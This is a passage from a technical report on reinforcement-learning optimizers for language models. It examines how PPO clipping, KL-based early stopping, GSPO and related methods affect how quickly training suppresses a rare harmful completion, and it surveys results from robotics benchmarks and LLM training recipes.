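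*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (Lei, Cheng and Tao, 2026) proposes MinPRO, which has no lower cut-off and weights each token's gradient by its own ratio times the smallest ratio among the tokens before it. A penalised opening token whose ratio has fallen to 0.3 still has 30% of its original weight, and the tokens after it get less weight because the new policy seldom reaches them.

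MinPRO's advantage depends on how outdated the samples are. On an 8-billion-parameter model with samples at least 32 updates old, MinPRO averaged 59.4% on seven mathematics benchmarks, while GRPO averaged 46.4%. With no added delay, MinPRO averaged 59.3%, GSPO 59.2% and GRPO 57.8%. The choice of ratio seems to matter much less for average performance when the samples are fresh.

### Which limit binds on a forbidden completion

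The table below gives lower edges, calculated by hand, for a harmful completion that depends on one token, assuming the probabilities of all other tokens don't change. For EPIC, that token has a probability of one in 100,000 and each of the others has a probability of 0.9.

| Method | Token 1 of 100 | Token 1 of 1,000 | Token 100 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO or GRPO | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| RLOO, whole completion | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
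| GSPO | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| FSPO | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| CTPO | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.78 |
| TAPO | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| EPIC | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.69 |
| MinPRO | none | none | none |

The push stops at these values, but a large step can still overshoot them. For the methods that pool several tokens, the values also assume that the other tokens use none of the shared allowance, though in training they often will. At 1,000 tokens, the standard deviation that Mao and colleagues measured implies a typical drift of about 0.95 in the logarithm of W, about three times GSPO's allowance of 0.30. Whether the decisive token keeps its push under GSPO then depends mostly on tokens unrelated to the harm.

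Token-level clipping limits suppression when the harm depends on one or a few tokens and training takes enough steps on the same batch for those tokens' probability ratios to fall to 0.8. It hardly matters when many tokens each give the model a chance to avoid the harm. GSPO's limit takes effect after a smaller fall in total probability when the completion is shorter, however many tokens matter. For example, it would stop pushing down a 20-token destructive command once the command's total probability had fallen by 0.6%, while token-level clipping would still let the probability of the decisive token fall by 20%.

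Developers are still divided between token-level clipping and GSPO. According to Li and colleagues, the developers of the 2026 models DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 used token-level clipping, while those of Ling-2.6, Qwen-AgentWorld and Harvey Tenet used GSPO.

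## Does stopping early on approximate KL slow the suppression of a rare output?

Because ratios can overshoot the clip range, some implementations of PPO add a second limit. They estimate the KL divergence between the current policy and the policy that produced the batch, and they end the round's training when the estimate gets too high. OpenAI gives this reason for the rule in Spinning Up, its teaching library. (A few variants stop on the ratios themselves instead.)

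Ending a round early also ends the updates that suppress any forbidden output in the batch. Removing a rare output takes very little true KL, but the libraries apply the stopping rule to an estimate computed from every sample in the batch.

### The rule in code

Spinning Up collects 4,000 actions per round and allows up to 80 gradient steps on the policy, each using the whole batch. Before each step, OpenAI's *Source code for spinup.algos.pytorch.ppo.ppo* runs this check:

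1. Subtract each sampled action's current log-probability from its log-probability under the old policy.
2. Average the differences over the batch.
3. If the average is above 1.5 times the target, end policy training for this round. Otherwise take the step.

The default target is 0.01, so the threshold is 0.015. At the first check the two policies are identical, so the estimate is zero and the first step always goes ahead. The code never undoes a step that crosses the threshold. The rule therefore limits the number of steps but not their size, and if the first step lowers a forbidden action's ratio to 0.14, the ratio stays there.

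The open-source library Stable-Baselines3 checks more often. By default, it trains on each batch for ten epochs in minibatches of 64, with no KL limit. If the user sets a target KL, the library estimates KL on each minibatch before training on it (*Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo*). If an estimate exceeds 1.5 times the target, training stops for that round, including all later epochs.

This difference matters for an output that appears only once in a batch. In Spinning Up, every sample contributes to at least one gradient step. In Stable-Baselines3, stopping on the 17th of 32 minibatches in the first epoch leaves half the samples unused, and the only forbidden action may be among them.

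### Estimating KL from samples

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three estimators that need only the ratio w of each sampled action:

- k1 = −log w
- k2 = ½(log w)²
- k3 = (w − 1) − log w

Averaging k1 over samples from the old policy gives an unbiased but noisy estimate, because k1 is negative for every action that has become more likely, and these negative values cancel positive ones. k2 is never negative but is slightly biased. k3 adds w − 1 to k1. This term averages zero under the old policy, so k3 is also unbiased, and it is never negative. Spinning Up uses k1 and Stable-Baselines3 uses k3.

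Schulman tested the estimators on two normal distributions with a true KL of 0.005. The standard deviation of a single k1 value was 20 times the true KL, compared with 1.42 times for k3. By hand calculation, an average of k1 over 64 such samples would exceed 0.015, three times the true KL, about 21% of the time. An average of k1 over 4,000 samples, or of k3 over just 64, would almost never exceed it. Each library's estimator therefore suits its batch size, at least for ordinary noise like this.

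### The true KL of removing a rare action

Suppose an action with a small probability p in some state falls to a ratio w, and the other actions absorb the difference proportionally. The KL divergence in that state is then approximately

p · (w − 1 − log w)

If the action's probability falls from 10^-4 to 10^-8, w is 10^-4 and the bracket is about 8.2, so the KL in that state is about 8 × 10^-4, a twelfth of a target of 0.01. If the policy visits the state once in a thousand steps, the state contributes about 8 × 10^-7 to the average KL. Even in that state alone, the action's probability would have to fall by a factor of more than 10^65 for the KL to reach 0.015.

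Li and colleagues prove a general version of this in their paper on masking whole completions. They take a context that the old policy reaches with probability ε, and set the KL to 1 there and to 0 everywhere else. The KL for the whole text is then ε, so a small average doesn't limit the change in a rare context. They treat this as a danger, but it helps someone trying to remove a rare output, because a limit on the true average would leave almost unlimited room to suppress it.

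### What the sampled estimate does instead

A forbidden token receives a direct penalty only in rounds where it appears in the batch, and in those rounds the sampled KL estimate gives it too much weight. A token with probability 10^-4 should have a weight of one in 10,000, but it has ten times that weight as one of 1,000 sampled tokens and 156 times in a minibatch of 64. If its probability falls by the same amount in a round whose batch doesn't contain it, that drop adds essentially nothing to the estimate. These errors average out over many rounds, but each decision to stop depends on a single batch.

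The table gives the amount that a single forbidden token adds to the estimate, for comparison with a threshold of 0.015.

| Ratio of the token | k1, 4,000 samples | k1, 1,000 samples | k1, 64 samples | k3, 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.00006 | 0.0002 | 0.0035 | 0.0004 |
| 0.14 | 0.0005 | 0.002 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The last row shows the probability falling from 10^-4 to 10^-8, a log ratio of −9.2. With a target of 0.01, this token alone is enough to stop the round under the Stable-Baselines3 rule once its ratio is below about 0.17. In Spinning Up, its ratio would have to fall to about 10^-26.

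A stop of this kind slows the token's own suppression very little, because clipping has already removed the gradient from its own penalty once its ratio falls below 0.8. The stop does cut off further updates from the other samples, including any other forbidden outputs in the batch. While the token's ratio is still above 0.8, it contributes at most about 2% of the approximate KL needed to reach the Stable-Baselines3 threshold.

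Stopping early on k3 can interrupt the suppression of a penalised token whose probability has risen since the batch was drawn. As Li and colleagues point out, k3 is very lopsided. It is 94.4 at a ratio of 100 but only 3.6 at a ratio of 0.01. In a minibatch of 64, a ratio of 100 adds about 1.5 to the estimate, a hundred times the threshold. Stable-Baselines3 would then end the round when PPO is pushing that token down hardest. Under k1, the same token lowers the estimate and makes a stop less likely.

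A trainer can avoid most of this by summing over the whole vocabulary at each sampled position, as Li and colleagues do using stored logits. The removal in the last row would then add about 0.00001 to the KL estimate for a minibatch of 64. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* also addresses the high variance of sampled estimates, which can even be negative. It uses Rao–Blackwellisation, a general technique that replaces a random quantity with its expected value wherever that value can be calculated.

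Hand-written examples would distort the estimate further. According to PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate*, k3 is unbiased only on tokens drawn from the sampling distribution. If a developer adds forbidden completions to the batch instead of waiting for the model to produce them, the average no longer estimates either KL divergence, and the rare tokens get far more weight than their probability warrants.

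### One budget for the whole batch

For small changes, the KL divergence is roughly half the variance of the log ratios. Spinning Up's threshold of 0.015 therefore corresponds to log ratios with a spread of about 0.17, or typical ratios between 0.84 and 1.19, so ordinary learning can end a round even when the ratios stay mostly inside the clip range. A forbidden token at a ratio of 0.8 contributes about 0.4% of that threshold, so in most rounds the other samples will determine when training stops.

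Early stopping slows suppression more when the steps are small. In the earlier two-action example, when the step size times the penalty is 0.05, three steps lower the forbidden action's ratio to 0.76. If changes elsewhere in the batch end the round after one step, the ratio only falls to 0.91. Reducing the action's probability tenfold then takes about 23 rounds instead of 8 or 9, counting only rounds in which the policy produced the action. When the product is 1, the first step alone lowers the ratio to 0.14, so early stopping barely slows suppression.

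Early stopping applies however large the penalty is, because the stopping condition is computed from probabilities, not advantages. A larger penalty makes each step bigger if advantage rescaling doesn't cancel the increase, but in a shared network it also changes the probabilities of other actions more, which may trigger the stop sooner. Rescaling often does cancel the increase. For example, Stable-Baselines3 rescales advantages within each minibatch by default, which can remove the effect of a penalty's size, as GRPO's rescaling does.

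Like early stopping, clipping does not depend on the size of a penalty, but it acts on each sample separately. Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, prove that the clipped objective has the same gradient as a KL penalty towards the old policy with a separate weight for each sample. The weight is zero until clipping acts and then equals w|A|, which exactly cancels the sample's policy gradient. Early stopping removes the remaining steps for every sample, including penalised ones whose probability has hardly changed.

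### Rules in language-model training

Early stopping seems less common in libraries for language models, and where it exists, its threshold can be very loose. In version 0.11.4 of the TRL library, Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documents it as an option that is off by default, with a target of 1.0 and a stop when the estimate exceeds the target by more than 50%. The resulting threshold of 1.5 is a hundred times Spinning Up's. If the estimate is a mean log ratio per token, a single token with a log ratio of −9.2 could push it past 1.5 only in a batch of six tokens or fewer, assuming the other tokens contribute nothing.

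The same version skips minibatches with high ratios, with a default threshold of 10. A suppressed token has a low ratio, so it won't trigger a skip, but high ratios on other tokens could cause the trainer to skip the minibatch that contains the suppressed token. The later edition of Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* lists neither option and only logs the approximate KL.

Newer rules drop individual completions and let the round continue. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open-weight language model, describes a rule that drops a whole completion from the policy update if its advantage is negative and the average of k1 over its tokens exceeds a threshold δ. The reasoning is that a model learns most from its own mistakes, but badly outdated mistakes can mislead or destabilise training.

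For a penalised completion, this condition is the same as GSPO's lower clipping bound, with δ in place of about 0.0003. DeepSeek applies it in addition to token-level clipping. When the harm depends on one token, short completions lose their penalty sooner because that token's change is averaged over fewer tokens. A drop of 9.2 in one token's log probability averages 0.46 over 20 tokens and 0.009 over 1,000. Swift, another training library, offers DeepSeek's rule as an option that is off by default.

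NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of ProRLv2 in NeMo RL* recommends a stricter filter, which discards any completion whose token ratios have a geometric mean outside the range 0.999 to 1.002. These ratios compare the training software's probabilities with the generating software's, so numerical mismatch alone can cause the filter to discard a forbidden completion and its penalty before the first gradient step.

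Experiments with these filters have measured average skill rather than suppression. *CARM* (2026) compares dropping all outdated completions with dropping only the penalised ones, on a 9-billion-parameter model. Dropping all of them gave 75.6% on competition mathematics and 50.6% on programming, while dropping only the penalised ones gave 60.3% and 42.2%. Both versions discard outdated penalised completions, so the comparison doesn't show whether keeping them would help or hurt.

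All these rules are separate from the KL penalty towards the starting model, though the settings have confusingly similar names. In TRL 0.11.4, "target_kl" controls early stopping, while a separate "target" of 6.0 adjusts the penalty towards the reference model. In verl, as documented in *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*, "target_kl" belongs to that penalty instead. The early-stopping limit resets every round, but distance from the starting model accumulates over the whole run, so the penalty affects how rare a forbidden output can finally become.

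## How often do updates overshoot the clip range in control and game benchmarks?

In simulated robotics tasks, many of PPO's ratios end a round outside the clip range, a few of them very far outside it. Most of the measurements come from MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which a policy learns to move figures such as the one-legged Hopper, the four-legged Ant and the Humanoid. An action is a list of numbers, one per joint, which the policy usually draws from normal distributions, so the ratio compares probability densities rather than token probabilities. Atari games are closer to language models in this respect, because the policy picks from a short list of moves.

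### The first measurements

Clipping doesn't strictly limit how far the policy moves. This finding goes back to *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas et al., 2018), which later papers cite for it.

Engstrom and colleagues trained Humanoid agents with standard PPO, a stripped-down PPO and TRPO. At regular intervals they recorded the largest ratio in the batch and the mean KL divergence between successive policies. In both versions of PPO, the largest ratio repeatedly exceeded the upper limit of the clip range, while the mean KL stayed low compared with TRPO's ceiling of 0.07. They found much the same pattern on actions that training hadn't used.

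These two results are compatible because a few outliers barely change the average over a large batch. In a batch of 2,048 actions, one action with a ratio of 4 adds only about 0.0008 to the k3 estimate of KL.

Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, prove that the KL divergence can be infinite even when a sampled action's ratio stays inside the clip range. For example, if three actions have probabilities 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001 and the batch contains only the first, an update could leave the first at 0.5 and reduce the third to 0. The sampled ratio would be 1 and the KL divergence infinite. Clipping therefore doesn't limit how far a forbidden output's probability can fall when that output is missing from the batch, although no penalty directly pushes it down either.

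### How a clipped ratio keeps moving

When clipping removes one sample's gradient, the other samples still change the parameters. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* (Tomar, Shani and colleagues, 2020) explains that because the update averages over the batch, the policy still changes when some ratios are out of range. Clipping therefore only makes it less likely that a ratio leaves the range.

Wang, He and colleagues give the exact condition. Let g be the gradient of the whole clipped objective, and let ∇w be the direction in parameter space that raises one sample's ratio fastest. Suppose clipping has already removed that sample's own gradient. If

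(g · ∇w) · A > 0

then any small enough step along g moves the ratio further out of the range. For a penalised action A is negative, so the condition holds when the rest of the batch happens to be pushing that action's probability down. If the product is negative instead, the same step brings the ratio back towards the range.

Across the paper's benchmark tasks, the condition held for 25% to 45% of a million samples. The paper suggests two causes: similar gradients from different samples and the optimiser's momentum.

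The first cause could help suppress a harmful output that appears several times in a batch. Suppose one penalised token has a ratio of 0.76 and no longer receives a gradient, while a similar penalised token is at 0.95 and still does. Each step lowers the second token's log-probability by 0.1, and half of that change carries over to the first. After two steps, the second token is at 0.78 and the first has fallen to 0.69, even though its own gradient is zero. A forbidden output that appears only once in its batch gets no such help, and the other samples may equally raise its probability again.

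Wang, He and colleagues measured the ratios at the end of every round on six MuJoCo tasks, with ε = 0.2. On Hopper, Reacher and Walker2d, more than 30% were outside the clip range. The largest ratio exceeded 4 on every task.

The 30% figure can come mostly from small overshoots. If the logarithms of the ratios follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2, then by hand calculation about 31% of the ratios fall outside 0.8 to 1.2, most of them only slightly. However, the largest of 2,048 such ratios would typically be about 2, so maxima above 4 suggest that the actual distribution has a few far more extreme values.

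Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021), in *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, found heavy-tailed ratios in eight MuJoCo environments. They ran PPO without clipping and tracked the ratios over successive steps on a fixed batch. As the policy moved away from the one that produced the samples, extreme ratios became more common relative to ordinary ones. When the policy is a normal distribution, even a slight increase in its standard deviation can make an action far from the mean many times more likely. The largest ratio in a batch is therefore a poor guide to the ratio for a typical action.

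### How low a ratio can fall

Those maxima are all for actions that became more likely. The lowest ratio matters more for suppression, and the clearest figure is the 0.007 in *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO*. It comes from the Ant task with ε = 0.1, the setting at which PPO scored best, and a learning rate that fell steadily from 0.0003 to zero. The highest ratio was about 4.5. In natural logarithms, the extremes were −5 and +1.5, so the largest fall was much bigger than the largest rise.

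On Ant, at least one action fell to 0.007 of its original probability in a single round. A penalised action whose probability ratio stopped exactly at the clip range's lower edge of 0.9 in each round would need about 47 rounds to fall that far.

That is good evidence that clipping sets no lower bound on the ratio, but we shouldn't expect ratios like this for tokens, for several reasons. An Ant action has eight numbers, and when the policy draws them independently, the action's ratio is the product of eight density ratios. Suppose a sampled action lies one standard deviation from the old mean in each of the eight, and training then moves the mean another half a standard deviation away from the action in each. The combined ratio is e^−5, or about 0.007. Modest shifts in every joint multiply into a large change in the ratio, much as small changes to many tokens' probabilities can greatly change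 the probability of a completion.

The paper's settings also allow up to 20 epochs on 2,048 samples in minibatches of 32, or as many as 1,280 gradient steps per round. Lambert describes one to four steps per round as common practice for language models. The ratios kept spreading with more epochs, even with the same clip range and falling learning rate.

In *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025) trained PPO on Hopper with ε = 0.2, using either one or ten epochs per round. The largest ratio consistently exceeded the upper clip limit with ten epochs but stayed within it with one. It also stayed within the limit for the plain policy gradient, which has no clipping.

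This suggests that overshoot is less common in language-model training, which normally makes a single pass over the data. But one large step can still move the ratio outside the clip range, as in the two-action example above.

The ten-epoch version nevertheless learned better. Wang, Zhang and Gao attribute this to the value function, which trains alongside the policy and needs many steps to become accurate. When they gave the plain policy gradient more value-function updates, it matched or beat PPO on standard MuJoCo benchmarks. GRPO has no value function, so it doesn't get this benefit from extra epochs.

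Long training can make the ratios even harder to control. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) trained PPO agents on Atari games and MuJoCo tasks and tracked how many independent features the policy network's last hidden layer used. Performance eventually collapsed in three of six games and three of four MuJoCo tasks, and it collapsed sooner with more epochs per round. They found that clipping became ineffective as the features degraded and didn't prevent the collapse.

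In the collapsed networks, most neurons in that layer were inactive, and the policy chose actions almost at random, with the same probabilities in every state. Such a network can't make an action less likely in one dangerous state without making it less likely everywhere, so large drops in an action's probability would be useless for removing a specific behavior.

### What the proposed repairs do to a penalised action

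Most researchers who documented overshoot regarded it as a defect and designed methods to prevent it. Some of those methods would make a forbidden output harder to remove, and others would make it easier.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Policy Optimization*, blame the zero gradient itself. Once clipping has switched a sample off, nothing in that sample's term pulls its ratio back, while gradients from other samples can carry it further away. As a round goes on, more and more samples are in this state. Their method, SPO, replaces clipping with a quadratic penalty:

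wA − (|A| / 2ε) · (w − 1)²

For a penalised action, this expression is largest when the probability ratio is 1 − ε. Below that ratio, the gradient reverses and pushes the action's probability back up.

"Simple Policy Optimization" compares PPO and SPO on six MuJoCo tasks by averaging |w − 1| over each batch, where w is the probability ratio between the new and old policies, and recording the highest average in each run. With a three-layer policy network, PPO peaked at around 0.2 on four tasks, but at about 2,500 and 3,700 on the other two. With seven layers, its peaks ranged from 113 to about 4,000. SPO stayed below 0.2 with both networks. It earned more reward than PPO on all six tasks with the deeper network, but PPO did better on three of the six with the shallower one. PPO's ratios also grew uncontrollably on Atari with a larger image network, even with ε = 0.1.

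These enormous averages provide almost no information about suppression. A ratio can't go below 0, so an action that becomes less likely contributes at most 1 to the sum. Averages in the thousands can only come from actions that became vastly more likely.

Wang, He and colleagues proposed three variants of PPO. The first, *rollback*, keeps PPO's clip range but replaces the flat part of the objective with a gentle slope that pushes ratios back towards the range. Fewer ratios ended outside the range, and rewards improved on four of six MuJoCo tasks, though not significantly on Atari.

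The second, TR-PPO, keeps the flat part but applies it when the KL divergence in the sample's state, rather than the ratio, is too large. The third, Truly PPO, combines the two ideas. It always keeps the ordinary term wA, and subtracts a KL penalty when the KL divergence in that state exceeds a threshold, usually 0.03, and the update has improved the sample's term. On Walker2d, Truly PPO reached a target score in 54% of the timesteps PPO needed.

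Truly PPO constrains the policy as a whole more tightly than PPO does, but it constrains rare actions less. Cutting an action's probability a thousandfold, from 0.00001 to 0.00000001, adds only about 0.00006 to the KL divergence in its state, so the penalty doesn't apply unless other actions there have changed a lot. The objective never stops pushing the action's probability down.

The replacement in *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO*, called ESPO, also drops clipping. It trains on the plain term wA and ends the round when the batch average of |w − 1| exceeds a threshold, normally 0.25. The reasoning starts from a lower bound on the improvement in expected reward, which is proportional to

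average of wA − C · average of |w − 1|

Here C is a constant that depends on the largest advantage and on how heavily the task discounts future rewards. As the policy moves, the second part grows until the bound no longer guarantees any improvement. The theoretical value of C would make the steps impractically small, so ESPO uses a threshold tuned by experiment. ESPO beat clipped PPO on Ant, Walker2d and two Humanoid tasks, and its ratios stayed in a much narrower range.

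Suppressing a rare forbidden output is less likely to end the round under ESPO's stopping rule than under the KL rule in Stable-Baselines3, which a single token can trigger if its probability collapses. In a minibatch of 64, that token adds at most 1/64, or about 0.016, to ESPO's average, which has to reach 0.25 to end the round. But ordinary changes elsewhere in the batch can still end the round early.

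The table gives the slope of each objective with respect to a rare action's ratio, for an advantage of −1 and ε = 0.2. Training lowers the action's probability where the slope is negative and raises it where the slope is positive. The rollback column uses the authors' usual strength of 0.3. The last column assumes that Truly PPO's KL penalty is off and that ESPO hasn't yet ended the round.

| Ratio | PPO | PPO with rollback | SPO | Truly PPO or ESPO |
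|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.9 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +0.3 | +1.5 | −1 |
| 0.14 | 0 | +0.3 | +3.3 | −1 |

SPO already halves the push at a ratio of 0.9, and if a step happened to cut a forbidden action's ratio to 0.14, SPO would undo much of that drop. In the earlier two-action example, where the step size times the penalty is 0.05, PPO stops at a ratio of 0.76 after three steps. With the slope in the last column, ten steps would take the ratio to about 0.49. The decline slows because the effect on the log-probability is the slope times the ratio, and the ratio is shrinking.

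### Clipping restrains the ratios without bounding them

Clipping still limits the size of updates. Wang, He and colleagues ran PPO with ε = 0.6 and with no clipping. In both cases the largest ratios and KL divergences were far greater than with ε = 0.2, and training failed on all the MuJoCo tasks. They take this as a reply to Ilyas and colleagues, who had concluded that PPO's performance depends mainly on implementation tricks rather than clipping.

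Engstrom and colleagues got a different result when they tuned the unclipped version separately. The table shows rewards averaged over at least 80 agents each.

| Task | PPO | PPO without clipping | Policy learning rate, PPO | Policy learning rate, no clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3,292 | 2,867 | 0.0004 | 0.00007 |
| Hopper | 2,513 | 2,371 | 0.0003 | 0.00006 |
| Humanoid | 806 | 831 | 0.00015 | 0.00002 |

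Without clipping, PPO performed nearly as well as clipped PPO on Hopper, equally well on Humanoid and clearly worse on Walker2d. Differences in learning rate probably explain much of the disagreement between studies. The best unclipped settings used learning rates 5 to 7.5 times lower than the clipped ones, whereas Wang, He and colleagues seem to have kept their PPO rate of 0.0003 in the unclipped runs that failed. Garg and colleagues also report that unclipped PPO with a small learning rate controlled the KL divergence about as well as ordinary PPO.

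Trainers can omit clipping if they take smaller steps. This may do little to speed up the suppression of a rare forbidden output, since smaller steps also reduce how far its probability falls in each round. An unclipped penalty keeps lowering the probability after the ratio of new to old probability drops below 0.8, but reaching that ratio takes more steps.

A developer can't rely on overshoot to suppress a forbidden output quickly. Once a penalised action's ratio falls below the clip range, any further change comes from optimiser momentum and from updates on other samples. The objective doesn't direct this extra movement towards the action with the worst penalty, so the lowest ratio in a batch may belong to a mildly bad action, or even to a good one that the update made less likely by accident.

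In Garg and colleagues' MuJoCo runs, negative advantages developed extreme outliers as training went on, while positive ones did not. The largest individual pushes on an action's probability were therefore mostly downward, which gives some reason for optimism about fast suppression. But Garg and colleagues trace the outliers to a value function that overestimated actions that turned out badly, so the size of a push partly reflected estimation error rather than how bad the action was.

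## How often does clipping act when language models are trained?

Clipping acts much less often in language-model training than in simulated robotics. The MuJoCo experiments often took hundreds of gradient steps per round at learning rates around 0.0003. Language-model recipes usually take between one and sixteen steps per round, at learning rates 60 to 300 times lower. Published clip fractions range from less than 0.02% of tokens to a few percent of the loss. With one gradient step per round, the fraction is zero.

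### Removing clipping from two kinds of training

An early measurement comes from training on human feedback. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, used PPO to train models of about 7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and to hold helpful, harmless conversations. They took two gradient steps per batch at a learning rate of 0.000001. On average, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss per batch, for every combination of model and dataset. (Clipping can't act on the first step, so if the average covers both steps, the share on the second could be nearly 10%.)

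They then switched off clipping for both the policy and the value function. Learning hardly changed, and if anything the reward rose slightly. They explain this by saying that a pretrained model is already a good starting point for training. After the first token of an answer, their model put about 60% of the probability on its top choice at each position and more than 90% on its top 16. They argue that this makes destructive updates unlikely.

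By contrast, GRPO became unstable without clipping in Zhang and colleagues' runs on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 128 prompts per round with eight completions each, also with two gradient steps per round and a learning rate of 0.000001. The Dr. GRPO variant stayed stable without clipping and ended its 300 steps with a reward of 0.73, compared with 0.74 with clipping. A third objective, with neither the ratio nor clipping, collapsed after 120 to 180 steps in both of its runs unless the team added a strong KL penalty.

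With one gradient step per round, the ratio stays at 1, so clipping never acts and GRPO has no working limit. On Countdown, it improved for a while and then collapsed during an 800-step run. It also collapsed in a longer run with a KL penalty towards the starting model, weighted at 0.001, where the reward fell to zero around step 900. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics also deteriorated late in training. Clipped GRPO stayed stable for 400 steps with 8 gradient steps per round, and for 800 steps with 16. Reusing each batch was safer here than using it once, apparently because reuse allowed clipping to act.

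Both papers can be right. Their learning rates and numbers of steps per batch were the same, so those don't explain the difference, but the size of the advantages might. Countdown answers are either right or wrong, so the standard deviation of their rewards is at most 0.5. GRPO divides by this standard deviation, which at least doubles every advantage, and Dr. GRPO does not. If one completion in eight is right, its advantage is about 2.6 with the division and 0.875 without. Zhang and colleagues attribute Dr. GRPO's stability to its smaller updates. Ahmadian and colleagues also subtracted a KL penalty from the reward, with a weight of 0.03 or 0.10, while the main Countdown runs had none. The two set-ups differ in too many other ways to say which difference matters most, but clipping seems to matter more when the rest of the recipe produces larger updates.

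Zhang and colleagues' method, LGPO, replaces clipping with a rule that needs no old probabilities. It drops a completion from the update if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is above about 0.86. This kept training stable with one step per round, but it could hinder the removal of a forbidden output because it also drops penalised completions. On Countdown it dropped 24.7% of all tokens, and nearly half of those had a negative advantage. When the team dropped only the rewarded completions above the threshold and kept the penalised ones, training collapsed.

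Suppose a harmful completion opens with a token of probability 0.00001 and every later token has probability 0.9. By hand calculation, the geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.80 for a completion of 100 tokens and 0.89 for one of 1,000. LGPO would penalise only the shorter completion.

### Settings in published recipes

The next table lists settings from nine training recipes. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes Anthropic's early assistant. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) closely follows an older OpenAI set-up for summarising posts. The DAPO values are from *Two Clocks* (2026), in which Li, Quan and colleagues trained with DAPO's objective. *DeepSeek-R1*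 (2025) describes an open-weight reasoning model.

Three entries are from 2026. *GrepSeek* trains an agent to search collections of text, *MIND* trains a model for psychiatric consultations, and *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* includes a PPO run on Anthropic's conversation data.

| Recipe | ε | Gradient steps per round | Passes over each batch | Policy learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
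| InstructGPT, 2022 | 0.2 | 8 | 1 | – |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | 0.2 | – | 1, 2 or 4 | 1% of the pretraining rate |
| Summarisation set-up, 2024 | 0.2 | 4 | 4 | 0.000003 |
| *Back to Basics*, 2024 | – | 2 | 1 or 2 | 0.000001 |
| DAPO, 2025 | 0.2 down, 0.28 up | 16 | 1 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1, first stage, 2025 | 10 | 16 | 1 | 0.000003 |
| GrepSeek, 2026 | 0.2 | 8 | 1 | 0.000005 |
| MIND, 2026 | 0.10 to 0.18 | 2 | 1 | 0.000005 |
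| Activation-steering study, 2026 | 0.2 | – | – | 0.000001 |

The ε of 10 reported for DeepSeek-R1 looks like a misprint but is probably deliberate, because the paper discusses the choice. It says that a low ε can cut off the gradient for many tokens and make the model worse, while a high one may cause instability. An ε of 10 gives a clip range from −9 to 11. A ratio can't be negative, so a penalised token never reaches the lower edge, and clipping never removes its gradient. Any ε of 1 or more has the same effect. The model's second stage, which adds training on harmlessness with a separate safety reward model, kept most of the first stage's settings. If ε was among them, clipping set no effective lower limit on the ratio when DeepSeek trained against unsafe answers.

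The number of passes through each batch matters as much as ε for suppressing a forbidden output. Most of these recipes make one pass, so a completion's own penalty can't trigger clipping before its only gradient step. Clipping can remove the penalty only if updates from earlier minibatches have already lowered the token's probability by more than 20%, which seems unlikely for a forbidden completion that resembles nothing else in the batch. In the four-pass summarisation set-up, the first pass alone could take the ratio below 0.8 and leave the penalty with no effect in the other three.

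Li and colleagues measured how the clip fraction, the share of tokens whose gradient is removed by ratio clipping, depends on the learning rate. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO, using DAPO's clip range and eight gradient steps per round. The clip fraction was below 0.02% at a learning rate of 0.000001 and roughly 0.1% at 0.000005 and 0.00001. Within each round, it started at zero and grew with every step.

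The clipped fraction can also change during training. *DCPO* (2025) reports that under GRPO it rose for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and fell for models with 7 and 14 billion. GSPO is the exception to these low figures. Zheng and colleagues found that it clips about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO.

### Ratios that start away from 1

All of this assumes that the ratio starts each round at 1. That assumption fails if the trainer takes the old probabilities from the software that generated the text, because the generating and training programs add numbers in different orders and often at different precision. Computers round after each addition, so these differences affect the computed probabilities.

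Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, measured the gap on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before any training. They asked the model 500 questions and compared its probabilities for the first token of the answer in BF16, FP16 and FP8 with those in 32-bit arithmetic. BF16 and FP16 are 16-bit number formats, and BF16 keeps fewer digits. FP8 is a coarser 8-bit format, which they simulated by rounding the model's weights.

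| Format used for sampling | Ratio off by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.10 | By more than 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 0.01% of tokens or fewer | 0% | 0% |
| BF16 | 11.5% to 12.8% | 2.9% to 3.9% | 0.2% to 0.3% |
| FP8 weights | 34.7% | 22.4% | 10.7% |

The BF16 row covers efficient implementations of the model's attention layers. A more basic one that rounds at an intermediate stage did far worse.

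Wu and Xu conclude that with FP8 sampling and ε = 0.2, PPO would clip about one token in ten at its first step. The true share is probably half that, because each edge of the clip range applies to only one sign of the advantage. By the same reasoning, BF16 sampling would clip between 0.1% and 0.2% of tokens, at least as many as Li and colleagues counted in their faster runs. The share over whole completions may be lower, because the first token of an answer is often less certain than later ones. Still, some of the clipping that a trainer logs in such a system may come from rounding error.

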